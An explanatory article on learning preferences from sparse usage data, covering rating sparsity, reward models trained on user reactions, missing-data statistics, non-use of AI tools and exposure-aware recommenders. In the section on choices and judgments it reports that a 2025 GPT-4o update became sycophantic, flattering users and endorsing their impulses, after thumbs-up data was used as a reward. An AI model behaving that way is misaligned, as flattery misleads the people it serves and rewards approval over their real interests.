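# Inferring human preferences from non-participation when AI systems learn from usage data

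## What usage data records and what it leaves blank

Usage data is a computer system's record of what people do with it: which links they click, how many stars they give, which suggestions they accept or rewrite, what they type, and whether they come back the next day. AI companies train models on this record and use it to judge how good a model is. Both uses require inferring people's opinions from their behaviour, and most behaviour comes with no stated opinion. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of conversations with a coding assistant at Google and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of the turns.

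The other 99.4% are an example of non-participation, which means any absence from usage data, whatever its cause. People may leave no reaction because they disliked what they saw, never saw it, or liked it well enough but had other things to do. Inferring preferences from non-participation means working out which of these happened, and how much anyone can say about the views of people who never expressed them.

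Usage data records two kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgment that someone gives deliberately, such as a star rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour that an analyst reads as a judgment, such as a click, an edit or a return visit. It accumulates without anyone making an effort, but it is harder to interpret. A click may be an accident, as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes, and a purchase may be a present for somebody else.

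### How AI systems learn from usage data

A recommender picks items, such as songs or posts, to show to a particular person. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) describes a common design in which the data forms a grid with a row for each user and a column for each item. The system holds a short list of numbers for each user (roughly, their tastes) and another for each item (its attributes). It predicts a score by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the grid, and the system then ranks the items that the user has not yet touched. The grid is mostly empty, and *Recommender Systems* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues) puts the filled share of typical rating collections at 1% to 5%. With star ratings, the filled cells can be enough, since they include bad marks as well as good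 ones. With clicks, every filled cell is a 1, so the system needs the blanks for contrast, and many methods treat them as dislikes. Liang and colleagues call this a mistake, since many items go unclicked only because the user never saw them. Some recommenders now predict a range of reactions. The trade outlet PPC Land reported that the feed-ranking code released by the social network X estimates the probability of 15 reactions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports.

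A reward model predicts how people would judge an output, and developers use its predictions to train another model. That second model's rule for choosing outputs is its policy, though people often call the model itself the policy. In the training loop Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights based on the scores. The reward model's own training examples usually come from annotators who work through a set list. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used reactions from people chatting with Meta AI, who can hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart. About 0.1% of answers get one. The team labelled those answers 1 and all others 0, then trained a model to estimate the chance that an answer will get a heart,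 using a million examples in which they had raised the share of hearts to 10%. They call the heart a practical proxy for satisfaction and do not claim to measure satisfaction itself. A 0 in their data may mean that the answer was bad, or that it was good but the reader closed the app without reacting.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on users' reactions. Cursor's code editor has a model called Tab that proposes the programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the editor shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 0.25. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and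 its acceptance rate was 28% higher. We can't tell from these figures how many of the withheld suggestions programmers would have welcomed. Cursor now applies a similar method to its larger coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

A user's next message can serve as a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its answer with and without the user's reply in its context. Suppose a user asks for only YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. When the complaint is in context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, and training then makes it less likely to produce them. If the user leaves without replying, the usage data contains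 no message for the method to learn from.

### Five kinds of absence

Non-exposure means that the system never showed a person the option, so the person had no chance to react. A New Yorker who has never eaten at a particular restaurant in Las Vegas has not rejected it. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) makes the same point about academic libraries, where large numbers of ebooks show zero use. A newly bought title has no history of readers, so a recommender that relies on such histories will not recommend it until a reader finds it another way.

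Silence is different because the person did see or use the thing but gave no recorded reaction. Most of what happens in a chat window falls into this category. Satisfied users may most often just read an answer, copy a line from it and move on, which looks the same in the data as reading the answer and giving up.

Exit occurs when someone who has used the system stops. The log shows the date of their last entry but not why they stopped. Non-use is broader and includes everyone who does not use the system at all, by choice or not. These people may have no row in the data. Analysts sometimes exclude more people. Nam and colleagues studied only users with more than ten requests, a cut-off based on the median, to filter out people who had merely typed a greeting to try the tool. This was sensible for their purpose, but it also removed roughly half of the assistant's 10,000-odd users, some of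 whom may have tried it, found it inadequate and gone back to their old habits.

Some people use a system, perhaps every day, but switch off their history or opt out of data collection. To an analyst they can look like people who never used it, though they may be among its most contented users, or its most wary. An operator's deletion rules leave a similar gap. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and its analysis over time required records going back many months. It therefore relied on conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps longer than ordinary ones, and it warns that very good and very bad exchanges may be over-represented among them.

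### Choices, judgments and preferences

The entries that usage data does contain still need to be interpreted, because choices, judgments and preferences are different things. A choice is something a person did when they could have done something else, such as clicking a headline or skipping a video. A judgment is a person's evaluation of a particular thing, whether or not they express it. A preference is wanting one thing more than another. Someone can judge an answer satisfactory and still prefer a shorter one that nobody offered.

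The three can differ in ordinary use. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They describe people who skip quickly past videos of a kind they enjoy because their feed has grown repetitive and they want the algorithm to show them something else. A system that interprets the skip as dislike gets their judgment of the video wrong, though it may happen to satisfy their wish for variety.

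A sincere judgment can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. One of several changes in the update was the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company thought the changes had caused the problem in combination, not the ratings alone, but people evidently approved of answers that did not serve them well. The economic theory of revealed preference addresses when a choice discloses a preference, but the statistics that follow concern only the judgment.

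### When the missing entries can be ignored

For a single answer from an AI system, let Y be the user's judgment, 1 for satisfied and 0 for not. Let R be 1 if the system has recorded that judgment and 0 if it has not. Let X be what else the analyst knows about every answer, rated or not, such as its topic or the time of day. The propensity is the chance that R is 1. Statisticians sort missing data into three cases by what the propensity depends on. A café that asks its diners to fill in comment cards can illustrate all three.

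If the entries are missing completely at random (MCAR), the propensity doesn't depend on Y or X, so P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1). For example, suppose a waiter spills a drink over the box of cards and ruins some of them, good and bad alike. The surviving cards are a smaller but still fair sample.

Under "missing at random" (MAR), the propensity may depend on what the analyst knows, X, but once X is fixed it does not depend on the judgment, Y: P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X). Lunch customers are in a hurry and fill in fewer cards than evening customers, but at either meal a pleased diner is as likely to fill one in as a displeased diner. Suppose 600 people come for lunch, half of them pleased, and 5% fill in a card, while 400 come in the evening, 90% of them pleased, and 25% fill in a card. The café collects 130 cards, of which 105, or 81%, are favourable, though only 66% of its diners were pleased.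 The owner can correct this by weighting the favourable share of cards at each meal (50% at lunch and 90% in the evening) by the number of diners, which gives 66%.

Data is missing not at random (MNAR) when the probability that a person records a judgment depends on the judgment itself, even among people with the same observed characteristics X. For example, if two similar diners eat the same lunch, the one who hated the soup is more likely to leave a written comment.

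The repair works under MAR for a reason that takes one line of algebra. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | R = 1, X) = P(R = 1 | Y, X) × P(Y | X) / P(R = 1 | X).

Under MAR the first term on the right equals the denominator, the two cancel, and P(Y | X) remains. At each value of X, recorded judgments then have the same distribution as all judgments. Statisticians call such missingness ignorable because an analyst can estimate what people think without modelling who responds. Every value of X needs some recorded judgments, and in model fitting the parameters that govern responding must be separate from those that govern opinion. The analyst must still account for X, as the café's 81% shows. The larger difficulty is that nobody can confirm MAR from the log alone, because that would require the missing judgments.

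Song ratings appear to be missing not at random (MNAR). In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) surveyed 5,400 listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. About 94% said they very often rate songs they love and 78% songs they hate, compared with 36.5% for songs they feel neutral about. Ratings changed what the station played, so listeners had little reason to rate songs they were indifferent to. The same people then rated ten songs that the researchers had picked at random, and they gave four and five stars far less often than in their voluntary ratings. However, all 5,400 had volunteered for the study and already had at least ten ratings on file, so the sample includes few people who hardly ever rate anything.

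Ordinary testing will not expose the problem. Marlin and colleagues imagine a site that records only five-star ratings. A model that learns from this data will predict five stars for everything. It will score perfectly on ratings held back for testing, which are also all five stars, even if every unrated item deserves one star.

### Ten thousand answers

Suppose an AI assistant gives 10,000 answers, each to a different user. It receives 720 thumbs-up and 180 thumbs-down, and the other 9,100 users leave no rating. Of the 900 users who rated their answer, 80% approved. Each row below describes a situation that would produce exactly this log.

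| Users satisfied | Share of satisfied users who rate | Share of dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 720 (7.2%) | 100% | 1.9% |
| 6,000 (60%) | 12% | 4.5% |
| 8,000 (80%) | 9% | 9% |
| 9,000 (90%) | 8% | 18% |
| 9,820 (98.2%) | 7.3% | 100% |

A log of 720 thumbs-up and 180 thumbs-down from 10,000 users is consistent with very different levels of satisfaction. It could result from 6,000 satisfied users, if 12% of them left a thumbs-up and 4.5% of the other 4,000 left a thumbs-down. It could also result from 9,000 satisfied users, if 8% of them left a thumbs-up and 18% of the other 1,000 left a thumbs-down. So it is impossible to tell from the log whether 60% or 90% of users were satisfied. This is a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind collected would not determine the quantity sought, given the assumptions made.

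*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the general form. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, a the rate at which satisfied users respond, and b the rate at which dissatisfied users respond. The log determines only two products, qa = 0.072 and (1 − q)b = 0.018, which gives two equations in three unknowns. The average among raters estimates E[Y | R = 1], the satisfied share of people who rated, but the developer wants E[Y], the satisfied share of all users. An analyst who reports 80% for all users implicitly assumes that a and b are both 9%.

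Assigning an opinion to the silent users does not solve this problem. Counting all 9,100 as displeased lowers satisfaction to 7.2%, and counting them all as content raises it to 98.2%. These are the outer rows of the table, and each is correct only if every user with one opinion left a rating and hardly any with the other opinion did.

The usual direction of the error varies with the channel. Morandi and Viswanathan expect unhappy users to be over-represented in chatbot feedback, and they cite a deployment where the raw ratings gave 34% and a corrected estimate, which came from a model rather than direct measurement, gave 83%. When YouTube still used star ratings, Marlin and colleagues found that about 90% of them were the maximum, which could mean either that viewers loved nearly everything or that they mostly rated what they loved. A developer needs some knowledge of a and b from outside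 the log to choose between rows of the table, and the corrections for selective response all depend on where that knowledge comes from.

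## Finding out why people are absent from the data

Before estimating what absent people think, an analyst needs a list of everyone who could have appeared in the data and some idea of why each absent person is missing. The usage log records only people who did something, so the list has to come from another source, such as a payroll, a customer register, or a record of which accounts had a feature switched on.

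### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a hospital group with 10,000 staff buys an AI tool that summarises long email threads, and 600 people use it in the first month. Six yes-or-no fields for each person would explain much of the gap between those two numbers. Each row below counts only the people who passed the row above.

| Field | Question about each person | Yes | Share of these who used the tool |
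|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Do they work here and have an email account? | 10,000 | 6% |
| Offered | Did the IT department switch the tool on for them? | 6,000 | 10% |
| Displayed | Did the button appear on their screen? | 4,000 | 15% |
| Able to act | Would the button have worked if they had pressed it? | 3,000 | 20% |
| Noticed | Did they see it? | 1,500 | 40% |
| Acted | Did they use it? | 600 | 100% |

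A finance director who is paying for 10,000 licences needs the 6% figure, while a designer who wants to know whether the tool appeals to people needs a figure closer to the 40%. Anyone who quotes the 6% as proof that staff dislike the tool is counting 4,000 people who never had it as critics.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Say the staff includes 5,000 nurses, of whom 500 had the button on their screens and 150 used it, and 1,000 administrators, of whom 800 had the button and 160 used it. Administrators have the higher usage rate among all staff (16% to 3%), but nurses have the higher rate among people who had the button (30% to 20%). This doesn't mean that 30% of the other 4,500 nurses would use the tool if they had the button, since the 500 may be the ones who spend most of their day at a desk.

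"Noticed" is the hardest field to fill in. Software can record that a button was on screen for eight seconds, but not whether anyone read it. Counting people as having noticed the button only if they moved the cursor over it would inflate the 40%, because those people were probably already somewhat inclined to press it. The other fields are easier to fill in if the system records them as they happen, since a list of permissions from June won't show who had access in March.

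National figures on AI adoption also vary with the denominator. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US firms using AI at about 18%, based on the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. In a different survey, which asked individuals about themselves, about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

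The wording of a survey question also affects who counts as a non-user. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods and services, and by late 2025 about 10% said yes. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the figure jumped to about 18% after the bureau began asking about AI in any business function that November. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could have changed from a non-user to a user without doing anything new. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest figure under the new wording as 25.0% of establishments.

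The Census survey is also missing many businesses. About 117,000 responded during the months when it included extra questions on AI, a response rate of around 10%. If 18% of those use AI and we assume nothing about the other 90% of the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to about 92%. The extremes are implausible, but the 18% estimate depends on non-respondents resembling respondents after statistical adjustments.

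### Never starting, and stopping

Well before chatbots, researchers were studying people who don't use technology. Sally Wyatt's chapter *Non-users also matter* (2003) sorted people who were not on the internet by whether they had ever used it and whether they were absent by choice. Resisters had never wanted it, and rejecters had tried it and given it up. The excluded had never been able to get it, and the expelled had lost it, for instance because they could no longer pay. In a usage log, an expelled user, such as a student who loses the university's licence on graduating, looks the same as a rejecter who got fed up.

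Satchell and Dourish, in *Beyond The User*, gave a longer list in 2009: lagging adoption, active resistance, disenchantment, disenfranchisement, displacement and disinterest. Displacement covers people who use a technology through somebody else. If a manager has an assistant put all her questions to a chatbot, the log shows the assistant as a heavy user and has no record of the manager. Satchell and Dourish were wary of the idea of lagging adoption because it treats non-users as people who just haven't started yet. Nova (2009), in *About non-users of technologies*, contrasts lagging adoption with active resistance, where not using something takes effort, as it does for people who live off the grid.

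*On the Importance and Implications of Studying Technology Non-Use* (Baumer, Burrell and colleagues, 2015) argues that the line between using something and not using it is not always clear. Baumer had already found this in a questionnaire about Facebook, published with other colleagues as *Limiting, Leaving, and (Re)Lapsing* (2013), which covered more than 400 internet users, including people who had left the site. Reasons for leaving included privacy, lost productivity, the banality of what they read there, and a feeling of addiction. Some kept a partial connection, and some went back. An analyst who counts anyone inactive for 30 days as gone will therefore make mistakes, such as concluding that an accountant who needs a tool only at tax time quits every year.

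Some people are absent for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the product. A person may have no suitable device, or may work for a bank that blocks the site. The ban reflects the bank's view of the risk and isn't evidence of what its employees want. Cost is less clear-cut, because someone who won't pay $20 a month might happily use the same tool at $5. Other people don't know that a tool exists or what it can do. In the Census survey, about 10% of North Carolina businesses could not say whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

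A bad first experience does involve a judgment, though often a narrow one. Bloch, a lawyer, told Fortune (2026) that she had tried AI for legal research and found that it made things up, even when the tools were custom-built for legal work. She judged those tools on that task, and her judgment is weaker evidence about a model released a year later, which she may never try. People can also stop using AI for one task and keep using it for others, in which case the log shows an active user and no sign of the task they abandoned.

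Early experience seems to be connected with who stays. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that people who phrased their early requests in more varied ways tended to stay longer. The researchers make no causal claim, and people who already meant to stay may have experimented more. They left out anyone with three sessions or fewer, and Nam and colleagues' study of the coding assistant also left out its lightest users. Zhu and colleagues identified users by anonymised internet address, so someone whose address changed could look like one person leaving and another arriving.

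Finally, people may be content with something else, such as a rival chatbot, a spreadsheet, or a colleague who knows the answer. They may think well of the AI tool and still prefer what they have. From the tool's log alone, developers can't distinguish them from people who think the tool is useless.

### The reasons non-users give

Researchers can ask non-users directly through surveys. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker measures AI use at work through the Gallup Panel, a group of US adults recruited by random sampling. In August 2026, 16% of employees used AI daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. The other 47% used it less often or never. But only 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, so many of the 47% may have had no tool from their employer.

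Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, avoids this problem by looking only at organizations that make AI available. The figures come from a February 2026 Gallup study of 23,717 US employees, only some of whom were non-users with access to AI. People could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Worried about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
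| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Of these reasons, ethical opposition is the clearest preference about AI itself, and a better model might not change it. Wanting to keep working the same way is also a preference, but it may have more to do with the trouble of switching than with AI. A person worried about privacy objects to the terms on which the tool is available, but might like its answers very much. The belief that AI can't help is a prediction, which may be correct, say for a roofer, or may come from never having seen the tool do anything relevant.

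The second column helps show which reasons actually keep people away. Privacy worries are nearly as common among people who use AI occasionally as among those who never do, so they evidently don't stop everyone who has them. The gaps for ethics and usefulness are much larger, at 18 and 17 points. These are only correlations, though, and some people may have settled on an ethical objection after deciding for other reasons not to use AI. Other answers in Gallup's data concern the person's own position. Semafor's *Why your employees aren’t using AI* mentions fear of being replaced and feeling unprepared. Feeling unprepared is a reason to offer training and hardly counts as a preference.

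Businesses give a different mix of reasons. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that 63% of the state's firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months told the Census Bureau that it wasn't applicable to them. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, a similar share cited privacy or security, 7% cited cost, and 6% cited a lack of skilled workers. The Bureau collected these answers between November 2025 and February 2026, and asked only the 56% of firms that did not plan to use AI. Another 21% were unsure about their plans, and the data don't include their reasons for hesitating.

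In a euro-area study, by contrast, the most common barrier was a lack of relevant skills, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). The difference may be partly because the euro-area group included firms that already used AI sparingly, and a firm has to find some use for AI before it discovers that its staff lack the skills. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that the two barriers businesses cited most were lack of an identified need and limited AI skills.

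Users' opinions shouldn't be used to fill in the missing opinions of non-users. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing than before. But *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) notes that AI users are more likely to have had good jobs already, so an employer can't assume that other staff would save as much time.

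### Why chatbot users rarely give feedback

People who use a chatbot every day can still be missing from its ratings. *Feedback by Design*, by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), examines why. It cites an earlier dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 38,992 (3.8%) contained feedback. The researchers interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, including teachers and retired people, mostly used chatbots for simpler tasks such as asking general questions.

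Four of the five inexperienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback, and some remarked that the chatbot had never asked for any. They tended to give up when a conversation went wrong. The experienced users knew they could correct the model but often found it wasn't worth the effort. Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers:

- **Common ground:** the model loses track of the task, and the user starts again instead of explaining.
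- **Verifiability:** the model invents facts or sources, so checking whether it has taken a correction on board is hard work.
- **Communication:** the user can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- **Informativeness:** the model does too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again".

These habits leave misleading traces in a log. Restarting creates a second conversation, which might look like renewed interest. One interviewee described accepting a mediocre answer and fixing it by hand because that was quicker than asking again. Accepting the answer can look like satisfaction.

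The team then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that lets people comment on a highlighted passage, undo a step, or have the model ask them what they mean. Twenty people did one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT. Their feedback messages averaged 585 characters with FeedbackGPT and 242 with ChatGPT, and 91% of the messages said specifically what to change, compared with 66% for ChatGPT. Yet people rated the quality of the output almost the same, at 3.91 out of 5 for FeedbackGPT and 3.87 for ChatGPT, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often the models failed.

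All twenty participants were volunteers who already knew chatbots, and the tasks required them to give feedback, so the experiment can't show how many ordinary users would start rating answers if the buttons were better. It is still a good reason to be suspicious when ratings shift after a redesign, because the new buttons may have changed who responds while the quality of the answers stayed the same.

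### Conversations kept out of training

Privacy settings keep some conversations out of the training data. In 2025 ChatGPT's consumer accounts had a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which was on unless the user turned it off. OpenAI excluded business accounts from training by default. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether to allow training, in a pop-up window with the switch already on. Researchers sometimes require users to opt in instead, as they did for WildChat, the source of the conversations that Zhu and colleagues studied.

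There is little public evidence on how people who opt out differ from everyone else. They may well be more worried about privacy. They may also be more likely to discuss medical problems and clients' affairs, in which case the remaining conversations would include too few on those subjects to train a model well on them. An operator could compare the two groups on whatever it still records about both, such as country, subscription and frequency of use. It would also need to know who made the choice, because when a company's contract keeps its employees' conversations out of training, their absence is not evidence of what the employees think.

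Leaving the training switch on is weak evidence of consent. If 6% of 100,000 users turn training off, the settings data are the same whether 6,000 people object and all of them found and used the switch, or 30,000 object and only one in five found and used it.

An online experiment in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) shows how much a default can matter. When people were asked whether they would be organ donors, 42% agreed if they had to opt in, 82% if they had to opt out, and 79% if there was no default. The opt-out result was close to what people chose without a default, while the opt-in result was far below it. With chat logs, either default could be closer to what users would choose freely. A company could find out by showing a random sample of new users the same question it asks other users, but with neither answer selected.

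### Matching causes to records

The table lists the main causes of absence, how much each one reveals about preferences, and a record that could identify it. Several causes may apply to the same person.

| Cause of absence | What it says about preference | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never offered or shown the option | Nothing | Rollout and display records |
| No device, connection or account | Nothing | Survey of everyone eligible, including people offline |
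| Cost | The tool is worth less to them than its price, given their budget | Take-up when a random group gets a discount |
| Employer's ban or a lost licence | Nothing about the user; something about the employer | Access policies and licence end dates |
| Unaware of the tool or what it does | Nothing yet | Survey question on awareness; take-up after a demonstration |
| Distrust over data | An objection to the terms, not necessarily to the tool | Survey of non-users; take-up of a version that stores nothing |
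| Principled refusal | A preference against using AI, however good it is | Interview or survey of non-users |
| No need | Little value for their present tasks, if they understand what the tool can do | Survey of the tasks they do |
| Bad first experience | A judgment of one version on one task | First-session log with the model version; interview with people who left |
| Satisfaction with something else | A preference for the alternative over this tool | Survey of the other tools and methods they use |
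| Used it but gave no feedback | Unclear, since effort and interface affect who responds | Ratings requested from a random sample of users |
| Training switched off | An objection to this use of their data, if they made the choice themselves | Settings history showing the default and who changed it |

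## Separating rejection from never having seen the option

Suppose a music service wants to know which of two albums its 10,000 users like better. Its recommender showed album X to 1,000 of them and album Y to 100.

| Album | People who saw it | Clicks | Clicks as a share of all users | Clicks as a share of people who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| Y | 100 | 30 | 0.3% | 30% |

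Counting every missing click as a rejection puts X ahead by more than three to one. But 9,900 of the 9,970 people who didn't click Y never saw it. Among people who saw the albums, Y's click rate is three times X's.

The 30% can mislead as well, because the recommender chose who would see Y. Suppose Y is a heavy metal album and 1,000 of the service's 10,000 users are metal fans. The recommender showed it to 80 fans, of whom 28 clicked, and to 20 other users, of whom 2 clicked. Metal fans are 80% of the people who saw Y but only 10% of all users, so the 30% mostly reflects what metal fans think.

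### What clicks alone leave open

Many datasets record clicks but not what each person saw. Such data is called positive-unlabelled because a click marks a positive example and every other entry has no label. The unlabelled entries include items people saw and passed over, as well as items they would have clicked if they had seen them.

Let e be the chance that a person saw an item, and g the chance that they would click it if they saw it. Then

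P(click) = e × g.

Ten percent of users saw album X, and 10% of those clicked, so 1% of all users clicked. The log would look the same if everyone had seen X and 1% had clicked, or if 1% had seen it and all of them had clicked. This is another failure of identification, like the one with the assistant's 10,000 answers. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) says in general terms that the unknown part of the missing data's distribution is the mechanism that links exposure to how people would have reacted.

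Any method for this kind of data therefore needs an assumption or a number from elsewhere. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Implicit Feedback via Weakly Supervised Learning* (Wang et al., 2025), for example, presents a method that trains without negative examples. Its results are unbiased only if it has the correct overall share of positives, which it has to estimate by comparing the clicked entries with the unlabelled ones.

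### Treating every blank as weak evidence

The simplest approach is to count all the blanks as dislikes but not to take them very seriously. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, did this for a television recommender. They recorded r, the number of times a viewer had watched a show in full, and set a target of 1 if r was above zero and 0 otherwise. Training then minimised

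the sum over all viewer–show pairs of (1 + 40r) × (target − prediction)²,

plus a penalty that stops the model from fitting the log too closely. A show that someone watched once has a weight of 41, and a show they never watched has a weight of 1. The researchers chose 40 because it worked well in their experiments. They were quite aware that a blank might mean that the viewer hadn't heard of the show or couldn't watch at that hour, and that a recorded viewing might mean that someone had fallen asleep in front of the set.

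The formula gives every blank the same weight. If we apply it to the two albums, with a single prediction for each, the best prediction is 4,100 / (4,100 + 9,900), or 29%, for X and 1,230 / (1,230 + 9,970), or 11%, for Y. Both scores have gone up, but X is still ahead, and would stay ahead whatever weight we gave to clicks, as long as it was the same for both albums. The full model also takes each person's other choices into account, but its weights still don't distinguish someone who saw Y and scrolled past from someone who never saw it.

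### Estimating who saw what

Liang and colleagues give each blank its own weight, based on an estimate of whether the person saw the item. Their model has a hidden variable for every user and item, which is 1 if the user came across the item and 0 if not. A user who did come across it clicks or doesn't according to taste, and a user who didn't cannot click. In a simplified form (the original uses a bell curve where this has 1 − g), Bayes' rule gives

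P(saw it | no click) = e(1 − g) / [e(1 − g) + (1 − e)].

Suppose half of all users come across a song. If someone's listening history suggests an 80% chance that they would play it if they came across it, and they haven't played it, the chance that they came across it is 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. If their history suggests a 10% chance, it is 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%. The training procedure alternates between estimating exposure from tastes in this way and re-estimating tastes with each unplayed song weighted by its chance of exposure. An unplayed song that the person would probably love therefore gets very little weight.

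One listener in the dataset mostly played indie rock. Her training data included no plays of two of the most popular songs, one by the indie band Florence and the Machine and one by Katy Perry. The model inferred that she hadn't come across the first song and didn't like the second. She had listened to the Florence and the Machine song, but the researchers had held that play back for testing.

The starting value of e can depend on an item's popularity or on other information, such as its location. When it depends on location, the model gives little weight to a New Yorker's failure to visit a restaurant in Las Vegas. Liang and colleagues found that the model's performance depended heavily on how they set this starting value.

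The exposure model's gains over the method of Hu and colleagues were small. On a standard measure of how many held-back items appear in a user's top 20 recommendations, it scored 0.201 against 0.195 for songs and 0.139 against 0.128 for bookmarked research papers. Without location data, it scored slightly lower for check-ins at bars, shops and other venues, at 0.118 against 0.122. The held-back items were all things that people had found and chosen, so a model can score well on these tests by predicting what people come across and still be wrong about what they like.

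The method is also somewhat circular, because it uses a person's apparent tastes to explain their blanks, then uses those explanations to estimate their tastes. Someone who has heard every Radiohead album and got sick of the later ones will look like a fan who hasn't discovered them yet.

### Songs assigned at random

To test whether any of these methods recovers people's tastes, researchers need people's reactions to things they did not choose. The LaunchCast radio study by Marlin and colleagues collected such reactions in a survey, where listeners gave randomly picked songs far fewer high ratings than the songs they had chosen to rate on the station. About 1,700 of the survey ratings were for songs the same listener had already rated on the station, and the two sets agreed well, which suggests that the difference wasn't just due to people being in a harsher mood when they filled in the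 survey.

With both kinds of rating, the researchers could estimate how likely listeners were to have rated a song on LaunchCast, given their opinion of it.

| Listener's opinion of the song | Chance that the rating was on file |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was about 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion, even though 78% of listeners had said they very often rate songs they hate. This is probably because their ratings steered the station towards music they enjoyed, so they seldom heard songs they would hate and had few chances to rate them. The percentages in the table combine the chance of hearing a song with the chance of rating it.

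Marlin and colleagues then tested whether using the percentages improved predictions. They estimated the percentages from 400 listeners, trained models on about 218,000 voluntary ratings, and used them to predict the random-song ratings of 5,000 other listeners. The average error was 1.21 stars for a model that ignored the missing ratings and 0.71 stars for one that used the percentages.

They also had the model learn the percentages from the voluntary ratings, using the values in the table as a starting guess. This version still beat the model that ignored the problem, but it never came close to 0.71. It tended to settle on a solution in which almost every missing rating was two stars. The 4,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs therefore provided information that the model could not get from 218,000 voluntary ratings.

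### Weighting by the chance of being seen

If we know how likely each entry was to appear in the log, we can let the entries that did appear stand in for those that didn't. An entry with a propensity of 1 in 10 counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar entries that are missing. This is inverse propensity weighting, which statisticians had long used for surveys and medical studies. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to recommenders. Their estimate of a model's average error is

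(1 / number of user–item pairs) × the sum, over observed pairs, of error / propensity.

If the propensities are correct and none is zero, the weights cancel the uneven chances of observation on average, so the estimate is unbiased.

The same arithmetic works for album Y. A metal fan had an 80 in 1,000 chance of seeing it, so each fan's click counts 12.5 times, and the 28 clicks stand for 350 people. Everyone else had a 20 in 9,000 chance, so each of their clicks counts 450 times, and the two clicks stand for 900. That makes 1,250 people out of 10,000, or 12.5%. If the recommender had picked the audience for album X at random, Y's estimate would be slightly higher than X's 10%.

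This result is fragile, though. If one of the two non-fans hadn't clicked, the estimate for Y would have been 8%, and X would have won. Small propensities produce large weights, which make the answer depend on a handful of people. Analysts often cap the weights to reduce this dependence. With a cap of 50, album Y's estimate is 4.5%, and losing one non-fan's click would lower it only to 4%. This estimate is steadier but much too low, because the two clicks that should represent 900 people count for only 100.

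The calculation also assumes that the recommender chose at random which fans and which non-fans saw the album. If it picked those 20 non-fans because they had been playing a lot of loud guitar music, they represent the other 8,980 poorly. Weighting corrects only for differences that the propensities account for.

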